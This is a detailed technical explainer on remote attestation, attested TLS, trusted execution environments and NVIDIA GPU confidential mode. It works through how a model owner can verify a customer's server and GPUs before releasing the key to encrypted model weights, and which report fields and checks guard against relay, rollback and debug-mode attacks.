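# Remote attestation and attested TLS for checking a server before sending it an AI model

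## Why is an ordinary TLS connection not enough before sending a model?

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party what hardware and software it is using. TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts web traffic and much else on the internet. Attested TLS combines the two, so one party to an encrypted connection gets proof of what the other is running before sending it anything valuable. One use is protecting an AI model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, because anyone with a copy can run the model without its owner's permission.

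Suppose a laboratory wants to place its model on a server in a customer's data centre because the customer's records may not leave the building. The laboratory can ship encrypted weights with little risk, since they are useless without the key. But inference, the computation of an output from an input, normally needs the unencrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on data that stays encrypted, but *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) judged it too immature for models of this size. The customer's server must therefore receive the key and hold the decrypted weights in memory. On an ordinary server, the customer's administrator can write that memory to a disk and keep the model.

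The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols in numbered documents called RFCs, sets out a general architecture for remote attestation in *RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues). One of its examples is a manufacturer that wants to hide the details of a model from attackers, "potentially the customer themselves". The manufacturer's service first checks the device, then releases either the model or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device. For a large model, releasing the key is the practical choice because a key is about 32 bytes long, while the largest models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

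The laboratory is the model owner. The customer plays two parts, as host operator (it controls the physical machine, the network and the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines) and as data owner, whose documents go into the model. In a rented cloud those are separate organisations, and the distrust runs in more directions. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* has a list of the worries. Model owners fear that an administrator will extract the weights. Data owners fear that the host will read their data, or that the model's provider will misuse it. Host operators fear that the workload itself is malicious, and I'd say "fair enough" is the right response to that one, since

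 the laboratory is asking them to house a program whose memory they cannot inspect. Pattern Labs and Anthropic turn the whole tangle into a working rule: each party treats the others as attackers.

Opening a TLS connection to the server and checking its certificate is not enough for the laboratory to send the key safely, because the certificate does not prove enough about the server.

### Hashes, signatures and certificates

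A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, which is 32 bytes for the common function SHA-256. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Two parties can therefore check whether they hold the same program by comparing 32-byte hashes instead of the whole program.

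A digital signature needs a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly this message, but not who they are or whether the message is true.

A TLS client identifies a server by its certificate, a signed statement that a certain public key belongs to a certain name, such as model.customer.example. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate, typically after asking the applicant to prove control of the name, for instance by publishing the authority's chosen value on the site. The authority's own key usually has a certificate too, from a higher authority, and so on up to a root whose public key the client already stores. The client checks each signature with the public key in the next certificate up. If the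 chain reaches a stored root (a "trust anchor"), the client accepts that the key belongs to the name.

### The TLS 1.3 handshake

Rescorla's *RFC 9846* is the current specification of TLS 1.3. It replaced RFC 8446 in July 2026, according to the RFC Editor's *RFC 9846 on The Transport Layer Security (TLS) Protocol Version 1.3* (2026). A connection begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys and the server shows who it is. With the laboratory as the client, the messages run as follows.

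1. ClientHello. The laboratory picks a secret random number x and sends X = g^x, where g is a public constant. X is its key share. The message also carries a fresh random value and the protocol versions and ciphers that the laboratory supports.
2. ServerHello. The server picks its own secret y and sends Y = g^y. The laboratory computes Y^x and the server computes X^y. Both equal g^xy, which is now their shared secret.
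3. EncryptedExtensions, and sometimes CertificateRequest. These settle remaining settings and, if the server wants it, ask the client for a certificate as well. From here on everything travels encrypted.
4. Certificate. The server sends its certificate chain.
5. CertificateVerify. The server signs a hash of all the handshake messages so far, using the private key that matches its certificate.
6. Finished. The server sends a keyed hash over the whole handshake, which only a party that knows the shared secret can compute. The laboratory checks it and replies with a Finished message of its own.

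Key shares are computed in a group where powers are easy to compute but hard to undo. A small example uses remainders after division by 23, with g = 5. If x = 4 and y = 7, then X = 4 and Y = 17, and both sides arrive at the secret 8, because 17^4 and 4^7 leave the same remainder. An eavesdropper sees X and Y. With numbers this small, he can find x by trying each possible value, but that would take far too long in the groups that TLS uses. One of these is an elliptic curve called secp256r1, which applications must normally support.

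Exchanging key shares gives the laboratory a shared secret but doesn't show who else holds it. An attacker on the network could answer the ClientHello with his own key share, open a second connection to the real server, and read every message while passing it between the two. The server's signature in CertificateVerify prevents this because it covers the key shares X and Y and the rest of the handshake so far. A signature the real server made for the attacker's connection is therefore not valid for the laboratory's, and the attacker would need the server's private key to forge one that is.

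Both sides then derive several secrets from g^xy and the hash of the conversation. The traffic keys encrypt the data that follows. Another secret feeds the exporter, a function that lets a program above TLS obtain key material of its own:

```
exporter_secret = Derive-Secret(Main Secret, "exp master",
                                ClientHello ... server Finished)

exporter value  = HKDF-Expand-Label(
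                    Derive-Secret(exporter_secret, label, ""),
                    "exporter", Hash(context), length)
```

Here the main secret is derived from g^xy, and the program chooses the label and the context. Derive-Secret and HKDF-Expand-Label are hash-based functions that turn one secret into others. Client and server compute the same exporter value without sending it to each other. Each connection gives a different value because Rescorla forbids reusing key shares between connections, and the conversation contains fresh random values anyway. The value can therefore serve later as a fingerprint of one connection.

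### What the laboratory has learned so far

When the handshake ends, the laboratory knows that it shares keys with a holder of the private key for model.customer.example. TLS is designed to keep data visible only to the endpoints, even if an attacker controls the entire network. But the laboratory is worried about the customer, which is one of those endpoints. The customer owns the name, got the certificate honestly, and can read whatever arrives.

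The theft doesn't involve breaking any cryptography or changing the TLS handshake. The server's TLS software decrypts the key to the weights, as it should, and leaves it in ordinary memory, where the administrator can read it. The customer could also replace the inference program with one that saves the key to a file.

Even if the customer is honest, somebody else may have broken into its server. *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that a compromised endpoint can still present a valid certificate. The document is an IETF draft and its list of goals may change, but this point will still hold because a certificate contains a name and a key, with no information about software.

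The laboratory could issue the certificate itself, under a name that it controls, to keep the customer from obtaining its own certificate for that name. But the matching private key would still have to be on the customer's server, and on an ordinary server the administrator can copy that key as easily as the weights.

### Trusted execution environments

The laboratory lacks a place on the server that the customer cannot read. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides one by using hardware to isolate part of a processor's memory and execution from the host's own software. The processor keeps other programs, including the operating system's kernel and the hypervisor, out of that memory and typically encrypts it. It also disables debugging features such as breakpoints and traces, which would otherwise let the host watch the program run. Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that hardware has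 to enforce the isolation because if one kernel module did, another could switch it off.

A TEE may hold a single program, as with Intel's SGX, or a whole virtual machine, which is then called a confidential VM. The main technologies for confidential VMs are AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX. Normally a hypervisor can read all of a virtual machine's memory. The hypervisor of a confidential VM still starts and stops the machine and carries its network traffic, but it cannot read the machine's private memory. The laboratory can run more or less its usual software inside a confidential VM. However, this requires a larger trusted computing base (TCB) than a single program would need, because the TEE contains a complete operating system as well as the model. The TCB is all the hardware, firmware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold.

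The isolation has limits even when it works as designed. NVIDIA says its own architecture for such deployments doesn't protect against flaws in the application, and that the host operator can always refuse to run the workload. The laboratory can tolerate a refusal, since it leaks nothing. But it can't tolerate a bug that lets a user of the inference program read the program's memory, because that exposes the weights however good the hardware is. The isolation also doesn't cover network connections, so the program in the TEE has to set up its own secure channel.

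Mathematics can verify the signature on a statement about a TEE, but whether the statement is true depends on the chip's design and on the chip maker's keys staying secret. NVIDIA therefore claims too much when it writes that the hardware "mathematically proves the enclave is secure" ("enclave" is another word for a TEE). The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body whose threat model Pattern Labs and Anthropic adopt, states a more careful aim, which is to make reading a TEE's contents "not an economically or logically viable attack". That is largely a claim about cost, and the attack may cost less for a customer who has the machine in its own building and can open the case.

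### Attester, verifier and relying party

A TEE on the customer's server helps a laboratory only if the laboratory can tell that it is there. The hardware therefore produces an attestation report, a signed statement of measurements and settings. A measurement is a hash of the code and configuration loaded into the TEE. The evidence consists of the report and the certificates and logs needed to check it.

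Birkholz and colleagues divide the work among three main roles. The attester, which in the example is the confidential VM on the customer's server, produces the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence against reference values, the measurements that approved software should give, and issues an attestation result. The relying party, here the laboratory's service that holds the key, acts on that result. The verifier relies on an endorser, usually the chip maker, who vouches that the hardware measures and signs correctly. It also relies on a provider of reference values, who might be the laboratory itself if it built the inference software.

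The attester is also divided into a part that measures and a part that is measured, because a tampered program measuring itself would report the hash of the untampered version. RFC 9334 gives the example of a device whose read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, after which the bootloader measures the kernel. The verifier can trust each layer only as much as the layer beneath it, and must rely on the endorser's word for the bottom layer.

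The evidence can reach the verifier by two routes.

In the background-check arrangement, the attester sends its evidence to the relying party, which passes it to a verifier and waits for the result. The name comes from employers checking an applicant's claims with a former employer. The customer's server would send its evidence to the laboratory, which would forward it to, say, a verification service run by the chip maker.

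In the passport arrangement, the server (the attester) first gets a signed attestation result from the verifier, then presents it to the laboratory (the relying party), as a traveller shows a passport at a border. The server can keep the result and show it to several relying parties. The laboratory checks the verifier's signature and decides whether the result meets its own policy, without needing to contact the verifier.

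Mihalcea and colleagues consider the background check essential when the evidence must be as fresh as possible, and the passport better for scaling and when the relying party cannot reach the verifier. They also see a privacy problem with the background check, because an outside verifier learns which machines are talking to which relying parties, and when.

The background check seems fairly clearly the better choice for the laboratory, because it seldom releases keys, a mistake is permanent, and an old result could describe a machine that has since changed. The laboratory can also be its own verifier, since RFC 9334 allows one machine to both check the evidence and act on the result. It then doesn't have to trust an outside service or rely on one being online, but it must write or adopt the checking code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that validating attestation documents correctly may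 be a challenging engineering task with its own security pitfalls.

Real systems mix the background-check and passport models. In NVIDIA's design, a program inside the virtual machine sends evidence to a key broker, which forwards it to an attestation service, as in the background-check model. The broker then returns a signed token to the virtual machine, which presents the token when it requests the key, as in the passport model.

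### Three questions for the model owner

Whichever route the evidence takes, the laboratory needs three answers before it sends the key.

The laboratory needs to check that the hardware is genuine, because the customer could program an ordinary server to imitate a TEE and produce a plausible report. To rule this out, the report needs a signature that traces back to the chip maker through a certificate chain like the one in TLS, but with a different root.

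A genuine TEE will run whatever code the host operator loads into it. The customer could load an inference program that decrypts the weights and copies them out to a disk, and the hardware would still protect that program from interference. So the laboratory has to check that the code is what it expects by comparing the measurement in the attestation report with the reference value for software it has approved.

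An ordinary TLS connection doesn't prove that it ends inside the confidential VM that produced the attestation report. Suppose the customer has a genuine confidential VM running the approved code and an ordinary server that answers the laboratory's TLS connection. In a relay attack, the ordinary server responds to the laboratory's request for evidence by fetching a report from the confidential VM and passing it on. The signature is valid, the measurement matches, and the certificate carries the right name, so the laboratory sends its key to the ordinary server, where the administrator can read it.

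RFC 9334 says evidence should be tied securely to the environment it describes, so that nobody can pass off the claims of a more trustworthy machine as those of another. Mihalcea and colleagues go further and call for a cryptographic binding between the evidence and the specific connection, which they describe as paramount for every use they consider. They want this in addition to the certificate check, which still establishes whose server this is. To create the binding, a protocol has to put a common value into both the report and the connection. Otherwise, the laboratory can't tell that they belong to the same place, even if the report arrives with the certificate, because the certificate describes a name and the report describes a machine.

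## What does an attestation report contain, and why believe it?

The process that produces an attestation report begins before the confidential VM runs its first instruction. The laboratory supplies a virtual machine image containing an operating system and the inference program, and the customer's hypervisor loads it into memory. The hypervisor could load something else, so a component outside its control has to measure what is loaded. On AMD's server chips, that component is a separate security processor running AMD's firmware.

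### From launch to measurement

AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) divides the launch into three commands, which the hypervisor sends to this firmware.

1. SNP_LAUNCH_START. The firmware creates a record for the new VM, stores a policy that limits what the host may do to it, and sets a value called the launch digest to zero.
2. SNP_LAUNCH_UPDATE. The hypervisor hands over a page of memory, typically 4 kB. The firmware hashes the page, mixes the hash into the launch digest, and encrypts the page with a key that belongs to this VM alone. The hypervisor repeats the command for every page.
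3. SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH. The firmware stores the final digest as the VM's measurement and accepts no more pages for it. Only now can the hypervisor start the VM.

The digest covers each page's contents, address, type and access permissions. It also covers the starting values of the virtual processor's registers, which prevents the customer from loading the right code but starting it partway through to skip a security check.

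The digest does not cover the contents of every page. The firmware can encrypt a page without hashing its contents, and the digest then records only that such a page exists at a certain address. For the page that lists the processor's features, the firmware checks the values for safety instead of hashing them. The laboratory's software has to treat an unmeasured page as customer input that could contain anything.

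### The extend rule

A measurement register has a fixed size, but a machine loads many things as it starts. The hardware therefore offers software only one way to change the register, which is to extend it:

```
R_new = H(R_old || H(event))
```

H is a hash function, || joins two strings, and an event is usually a file or a setting that the machine is about to use. In a measured boot, each program hashes the next one, extends the register with that hash, and then starts the next program.

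Real hashes are too long to work through by hand, so suppose that every hash is a two-digit number, and that H hashes a joined pair by reading it as a single number and taking the remainder after division by 97. The firmware's hash is 12, the kernel's is 45 and the inference program's is 78. The register starts at 00. Joining 00 and 12 gives 0012, which leaves 12. Joining 12 and 45 gives 1245, which leaves 81. Joining 81 and 78 gives 8178, which leaves 30.

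| Events, in order | After event 1 | After event 2 | After event 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware (12), kernel (45), program (78) | 12 | 81 | 30 |
| Firmware (12), altered kernel (46), program (78) | 12 | 82 | 33 |
| Firmware (12), program (78), kernel (45) | 12 | 17 | 96 |

Changing the kernel changes the final value, and so does loading the same three components in a different order.

The toy hash is easy to cheat. Loading the altered kernel puts 82 in the register, but the customer can then get back to 30 by loading a program whose hash is 75, because 8275 also leaves a remainder of 30. AMD and Intel use SHA-384, which gives 48-byte hashes, and nobody knows a practical way to find such a program for it.

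Each program has to measure the next one before starting it, because a malicious kernel can record false measurements once it is running. It could extend the register with the hash of the approved inference program while starting a different one. But the kernel's own hash is already in the register, and the kernel can't remove it.

AMD's launch digest follows the same rule, with the details of the page added:

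```
digest_new = SHA-384(digest_old || SHA-384(page contents) ||
                     length, type and permissions || page address)
```

To compute the expected value, the laboratory must process the pages in the same order as the hypervisor. Page size does not affect this value, because the firmware treats a 2 MB page as a series of 4 kB pages.

A verifier can't recover the events from a register's value, so it needs either the expected final value or a log of the events. If it has a log, it replays the events starting from zero and checks whether the result matches the value in the signed report. The log doesn't need its own signature, because a false entry would produce a different result.

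### What the AMD and Intel reports contain

Once the VM is running, its software can request a report at any time. On Linux it uses the SNP_GET_REPORT call, according to *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*. The hypervisor carries the request to the security processor and returns the answer, but it can't read or alter either. The VM and the firmware encrypt and authenticate their messages with keys that the firmware placed in the VM's memory at launch. They also number the messages, so the hypervisor can't replay an old one.

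Intel's TDX works similarly, but Intel calls a confidential VM a trust domain and its signed report a quote. The main fields below come from AMD's specification and Intel's manual for its quoting library.

| Content | AMD SEV-SNP report | Intel TDX quote |
|---|---|---|
| What the VM contained at launch | MEASUREMENT, 48 bytes | MRTD, 48 bytes |
| What it loaded afterwards | No field | RTMR0 to RTMR3, 48 bytes each |
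| Data that the VM's software chooses | REPORT_DATA, 64 bytes | REPORTDATA, 64 bytes |
| Whether the host may debug the VM | POLICY, bit 19 | TDATTRIBUTES, bit 0 |
| Security versions of the firmware | Four TCB fields, 8 bytes each | TEE_TCB_SVN, 16 bytes |
| Which machine it is | CHIP_ID, 64 bytes | Platform identifier in the header, 16 bytes |

AMD's report is 1,184 bytes long. The last 512 bytes are the signature field, and the signature covers everything before that field. The format has changed over time, so a verifier should read the version number first. AMD's January 2025 specification describes version 3, while a parser documented on pkg.go.dev accepts versions 2 to 5.

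#### Measurements

AMD's measurement stops at launch, which is enough to cover the kernel if the hypervisor loads it then. Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains that the expected launch digest for Contrast, a product for running software in confidential VMs, covers the kernel, its command line and the initrd (the small temporary file system from which Linux starts). Software that the digest already covers must check anything the VM loads later. Some systems add a virtual TPM, a software version of a security chip, with its own extendable registers.

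Intel's quote includes such registers. MRTD covers the initial contents of the trust domain, and software inside can extend RTMR0 to RTMR3 as it starts. Phala, a company that hosts confidential VMs, describes one arrangement in its *Attestation Fields* documentation, in which RTMR0 covers the virtual hardware, RTMR1 the Linux kernel, RTMR2 the kernel's parameters and initrd, and RTMR3 the application. A laboratory that checked only MRTD on this system would miss a change to the inference program. The quote also includes a measurement of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates trust domains from the hypervisor and from one another.

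AMD also lets the laboratory identify approved software by signing an identity block, which contains the expected launch digest, the policy and a version number for the VM. If the hypervisor supplies this block at launch, the firmware compares the expected digest with the one it measured and stops the launch if they differ. The report then contains a hash of the laboratory's public key, so a verifier can check for that key instead of a particular measurement. However, the hypervisor can leave the block out, and an old release with a valid signature would still match. The laboratory therefore has to check the report for the key's hash and require a minimum version number.

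#### Report data

The firmware copies 64 bytes from the VM's software into the report data and signs them with the rest of the report. These bytes can hold a nonce or the hash of a public key. AMD says a valid signature proves that they came from the VM that the report describes. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an IETF draft by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), cautions that the firmware doesn't interpret the bytes, so a genuine report can contain the hash of a key without showing how the software generated that key or who else has a copy.

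Since October 2024, AMD's specification has also let the host request a report about a VM. If the host could choose the report data, the customer could put the hash of his own key into a report about the laboratory's software. AMD prevents this by filling the report data with zeros and marking the report as the host's request. A separate field, HOST_DATA, contains 32 bytes that the hypervisor chose at launch. The verifier should trust those bytes only if they equal a value it already expects.

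#### Policy and debug bits

The hypervisor passes the policy to the firmware when the launch starts, and nobody can change it during the VM's life. If the policy's debug bit is 1, the host can ask the firmware to decrypt any page of the VM's memory. Intel's debug bit, when set, gives the host access to the trust domain's memory and processor state, and Intel's manual calls such a domain "untrusted".

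AMD's bit 18 deserves the same suspicion because it lets the host attach a migration agent, a second confidential VM that can move the first to another machine. The firmware gives the agent the VM's internal record, including the key that encrypts memory pages during the move. A customer who wrote the agent could read the weights from those pages. AMD therefore counts the agent as part of the VM's trusted computing base and advises verifiers to check the agent's report too. The laboratory can avoid this risk by requiring bit 18 to be 0.

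#### TCB versions

A correct measurement gives little assurance if the firmware that produced it has a known vulnerability. Each firmware component has a security version number, and AMD's TCB version packs several of them into 8 bytes. On the server chips code-named Milan and Genoa, these numbers cover the processor's microcode, the SEV-SNP firmware, and the security processor's bootloader and operating system.

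The report has four TCB fields because the host can replace firmware while VMs are running. CURRENT_TCB is the version running now, and LAUNCH_TCB is the version that was running when the VM started. COMMITTED_TCB is the version the host can still roll back to. REPORTED_TCB is the version used to derive the signing key. The host can set it lower than the current version, for instance until its users have fetched new certificates.

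AMD gives the example of a machine that starts with firmware 1.51.1 and installs 1.51.21 provisionally. Until the host commits to the new version, it can return to the old one. If 1.51.1 has a flaw that exposes a VM's memory, the customer could install 1.51.21, pass a check of CURRENT_TCB alone, receive the key to the weights, and then return to 1.51.1. The laboratory should therefore apply its minimum to the committed version as well, and to the launch version in case the customer tampered with the VM under older firmware.

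#### Chip identifier

CHIP_ID identifies the processor, so a laboratory that knows which servers the customer bought for this purpose can refuse to send the key to any other. The host can hide the identifier, in which case the field contains zeros. A laboratory that relies on CHIP_ID should then refuse to send the key.

### From the signature to the maker's root

The Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) normally signs AMD's attestation reports. The firmware derives it from secrets unique to the chip and from the TCB version. AMD's root key (ARK) signs its own certificate and that of an intermediate key (ASK), which covers a product family. The ASK signs the VCEK's certificate. The open-source library *sev 8.0.0*, documented on Docs.rs, checks these signatures.

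The laboratory can download all of these certificates from AMD. According to the IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service*, a caller needs only the product family's name to get the root and intermediate certificates, but must already know a chip's hardware identifier to get that chip's own certificate.

The VCEK depends on the TCB version, so updating the firmware gives the chip a new key. Firmware can compute the keys for its own version and older ones, but not for newer ones. So if a flaw in old firmware lets an attacker extract its key, the keys of later versions stay safe. However, the attacker could still use the old key to sign a report that claims the newest version. The key's certificate includes the chip's hardware identifier and version numbers, including one for the microcode, as a package on pkg.go.dev shows. The verifier must compare these with the fields in the report to detect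 the false claim.

A cloud provider may use a different key, the Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK). AMD derives this key from a seed it keeps for that provider, and the provider loads the key into its machines. The certificate chain again starts at AMD's root, but passes through a separate intermediate key, which AMD's *Versioned Loaded Endorsement Key (VLEK) Certificate Definition* (2023) calls the ASVK. A VLEK certificate identifies the provider rather than a chip. For a server in the customer's own building, the laboratory should expect a VCEK.

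Intel's chain is longer because a program called the quoting enclave signs the report. The enclave runs in its own TEE and generates the attestation key.

1. Intel's root key signs an intermediate certificate, whose key signs the certificate of the machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK).
2. The PCK signs a report about the quoting enclave. The report data in it is the SHA-256 hash of the attestation key and some optional data, followed by 32 zero bytes.
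3. The attestation key signs the quote about the trust domain.

The verifier recomputes the hash to confirm that the attestation key belongs to the enclave described in the report signed by the PCK. It also compares that enclave's identity with the one Intel publishes, to reject keys from other programs.

Beyond the root of either chain, the laboratory has only the maker's word.

The attestation document from AWS Nitro Enclaves, a TEE that Amazon offers in its cloud, contains material similar to that in AMD's and Intel's reports. It has hashes of the enclave's image, kernel and application, with room for a nonce, a public key and other data from the software. It also has a timestamp, which AMD's and Intel's reports lack. In debug mode the hashes are all zeros. But Amazon's own hypervisor signs the document, and the certificate chain ends at Amazon's root. Amazon also operates the host, so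 the assurance that nobody can read the enclave's memory comes from the party that could read it. That may be acceptable to a laboratory that distrusts only a customer renting from Amazon, but it gives no independent protection from Amazon itself.

### The verifier's checks

The laboratory can't trust the fields of a report until it knows that a genuine chip signed them, so it runs the checks in the following order.

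1. Certificate chain. The laboratory follows the certificates from the attestation key to a root that it stored in advance. Without this check, the customer can generate his own key, write a report with the right measurement, and sign it on a laptop.
2. Revocation. The laboratory looks for each certificate in the maker's list of withdrawn ones. AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS Interface Specification* (2025) includes a request for this list. If the laboratory skips it, a person who has stolen an attestation key can go on signing false reports after the maker has found out. An old list has the same effect, so the laboratory shouldn't accept whatever copy the customer sends along.
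3. Signature. The laboratory checks the signature over the whole report with the public key from the certificate, then compares the chip identifier and versions in the two. Otherwise the customer can take a genuine report about some other VM and overwrite the measurement.
4. Nonce. The laboratory sends a fresh random value and looks for it in the report data, either as it is or hashed together with something else. Without a nonce, the customer can save a report from a day when the server ran approved software and replay it after loading another program.
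5. Debug off. The customer could launch exactly the approved image with debugging allowed, and read the weights from memory as soon as they arrive. On AMD's chips the measurement wouldn't reveal this, because the launch digest covers the pages and not the policy.
6. Minimum TCB version. Without a minimum, the customer can run genuine but outdated firmware, exploit a published flaw in it, and still produce a report with a valid signature.
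7. Measurement. The laboratory compares the launch measurement, and any later ones, with its reference values. Otherwise a genuine TEE could be protecting a program that steals the weights.
8. Report data. The laboratory checks that the report contains the hash of the key to which it is about to encrypt. Omitting this allows a relay attack.

How the report data relates to a TLS connection and where the reference values come from are separate topics. If the server has GPUs, each GPU needs a similar set of checks.

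Code that performs all eight checks can still reach the wrong decision. Intel's verification function returns "success" whenever its inputs have the right format and valid signatures. It puts the verdict on the machine in a separate variable, which may read "out of date". A third output shows whether the revocation lists and version data have expired, and expiry alone doesn't cause an error. A programmer who tests only the return value would therefore accept an unpatched machine. For the strict policy, Intel tells callers to require success, no expiry and a verdict of OK, and to get the current time from a trusted source.

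Intel has several verdicts between OK and rejection that leave the decision to the relying party. One means the machine needs a different hardware configuration, and another means the software in the trust domain must contain a workaround. "Relaunch advised" means the machine is up to date now but the trust domain started on an older version. The laboratory has little reason to accept any of these, because the customer can usually patch, reconfigure or restart the server, and a delay would do much less harm than losing the weights. The workaround verdict is the most likely exception, because the laboratory built the software and can find out whether it has the workaround.

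### Who should run the checks

A laboratory that acts as its own verifier trusts only the chip maker, and it doesn't have to write all the code itself. Intel, for example, supplies an appraisal engine that compares attestation results with policies. The laboratory still needs fresh certificates, revocation lists and version data from the chip maker. These are signed, so anyone can deliver them as long as the laboratory checks the dates.

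Cohere develops language models, and its *Remote Attestation* describes a commercial service in which the user checks a confidential VM before sending private data to the model inside it. On AMD machines, a proxy on the user's side sends a nonce and checks the CPU's evidence itself. On Intel machines, a service called Intel Trust Authority checks the evidence and issues a signed token, valid for a few minutes, which the proxy then verifies.

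For a TDX machine, using Intel's service doesn't require the user to trust another company, but it does add a new risk. Anyone who obtains the service's signing key or alters its software could issue false tokens for any number of machines without touching a chip. Intel partly addresses this with what Cohere calls Faithful Verification. A user submits a token and receives quotes showing that every service component involved in issuing it ran unmodified code inside Intel's SGX enclaves. This protects against a rogue operator at the service but not against a flaw in SGX, and it gives the user more quotes to verify.

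Tokens let a relying party that deals with several kinds of hardware check one format instead of several. The IETF draft *TDX EAT profile* (2024) gives standard names to the TDX measurements in such tokens. The laboratory could then apply its own policy to the individual measurements. If it checks only for a verdict of "passed", it also relies on the service to apply the right policy.

A cloud provider can also run the verifier, which is the least work for a company that already trusts its provider. But the result gives very little assurance to a model owner who thinks the provider might steal the model, because the host operator is then judging evidence about its own machine. The laboratory would have the same problem if it accepted a token from a verifier in the customer's data centre. That verifier would need to run in a TEE itself, and the laboratory would have to check that TEE's report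 before believing any of the verifier's results.

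## How are the GPUs brought into the check?

A CPU's attestation report describes the confidential VM, but most of a large model's arithmetic runs on GPUs or other accelerators. An accelerator is a separate device with its own memory and firmware, usually connected to the CPU by PCIe, the standard bus for expansion cards. The inference program has to copy the weights into the accelerator's memory, which the CPU's memory encryption doesn't protect.

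With an ordinary GPU, the customer could pass every check on the CPU's report and still take the weights, because attacks on the GPU or its traffic don't change the VM's measurement. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) explains that a host administrator can normally read and change a GPU's memory and control registers directly. The administrator could also record the traffic on the PCIe bus. Pattern Labs and Anthropic add that accelerators have memory dumps and performance counters that are meant for debugging and measurement but get around the isolation.

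### NVIDIA's confidential mode, step by step

NVIDIA introduced a confidential mode with its Hopper GPUs (such as the H100) and kept it in the newer Blackwell GPUs (such as the B200). The company has published few details of how the mode works. Gu and colleagues reconstructed how it works on an H100 by modifying the open-source parts of the driver, intercepting the driver's messages and reading NVIDIA's patents.

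1. Device key. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique private key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Neither the host nor the driver can read the private key.
2. Secure boot. The GPU's internal processors run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU mixes a fused secret with measurements of this firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware gives a different key. The device key signs the attestation key's certificate.
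3. Session. The driver, which runs inside the confidential VM, agrees on a shared secret with the GPU using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol for authenticating hardware. On an H100 the two sides derive 44 keys from it, for different channels and directions.
4. Firewall. The GPU blocks the host from its protected memory and from most registers. When Gu and colleagues read through the whole register space, 99.78% of the positions returned zero. Another 1,042 positions still returned values, and NVIDIA hasn't published what they all do.
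5. Signed measurements. A verifier sends a nonce, and the GPU signs a report with its attestation key. The report has 64 records with hashes of firmware and configuration, and it identifies the versions of the driver and of the VBIOS, the GPU's start-up firmware.
6. Comparison. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to its own stored copy of NVIDIA's root, and asks NVIDIA whether it has revoked any of them. It then downloads NVIDIA's reference manifests, which are signed lists of the expected hashes for each driver and VBIOS version, and compares them with the report.
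7. Approval. If everything matches, the user can set the GPU to a state called READY.

The steps for checking a single Blackwell GPU are identical, according to NVIDIA's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*.

The session exists before anyone has checked the GPU. Gu and colleagues traced the key exchange to a point before attestation and describe READY as the user's choice, although Asad and Grunseid (2026) write in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* that the GPU releases its session keys only after attestation succeeds. The laboratory's own software in the VM should therefore send weights only to a GPU that has passed attestation. The CPU's measurement then shows that the VM runs this software.

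The verifier downloads the manifest for whatever version the GPU reports, so an old VBIOS with a known flaw would match its own manifest. Unless NVIDIA has revoked that manifest, the laboratory needs to set a minimum version here too. It also needs to refuse GPUs in debug mode, because NVIDIA's profiler can trace what the GPU is running only when that mode is on. Asad and Grunseid had to switch it on to time individual operations.

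### The encrypted path between CPU and GPU

The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, and the CPU can't read the GPU's protected memory. To send the weights to the GPU, software in the VM encrypts them with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that both devices can reach. A copy engine on the GPU fetches the encrypted data and decrypts it into protected memory. Each channel also keeps a counter, so the host can't replay an old message.

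Gu and colleagues examined six kinds of traffic between the VM and the GPU and found leaks in the metadata. The host can see the headers of the driver's commands, estimate the size of some transfers from their timing, and alter some of the signals that report a finished task. They couldn't confirm how the GPU software protects the weights, because the weights pass through closed-source parts of CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. They saw the software fetch the right keys and call encryption functions, but listed the security of this transfer as unknown.

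Asad and Grunseid have since supplied some of the missing evidence. They copied 8.25 GiB from a GPU to the VM and counted 8.44 GiB passing through the decryption function. The weights travel in the other direction, but NVIDIA is unlikely to encrypt only the results.

Staging buffers are slow. A newer standard called TDISP would avoid them by letting the GPU read the VM's private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. Linux gained initial support for the link encryption in February 2026, but Asad and Grunseid report that the rest of the TDISP support wasn't yet available on their machines in June.

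Once the weights arrive, a Hopper GPU stores them unencrypted in its memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists this as one of the H100's main security gaps and says that Blackwell closes it by encrypting the memory. On Hopper, the firewall still stops the host's software from reading the memory, so an attacker would need to probe the memory inside the chip package. NVIDIA does not promise protection against physical attacks.

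### Who checks the GPU

A local verifier inside the confidential VM can make the comparison, using manifests it downloads from NVIDIA. Alternatively, the VM can send the GPU's evidence to the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which makes the comparison and returns a signed token. NVIDIA recommends NRAS in a page called *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)* and says that the service itself runs in an attested enclave.

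The laboratory receives only a verdict from a local verifier, and it can trust that verdict because the CPU's measurement covers the verifier's code. The customer controls the network and can block the requests to NVIDIA, so the verifier must treat a missing answer as a failure. Someone who stole NRAS's signing key could issue false tokens, and the same risk applies to Intel's verification service.

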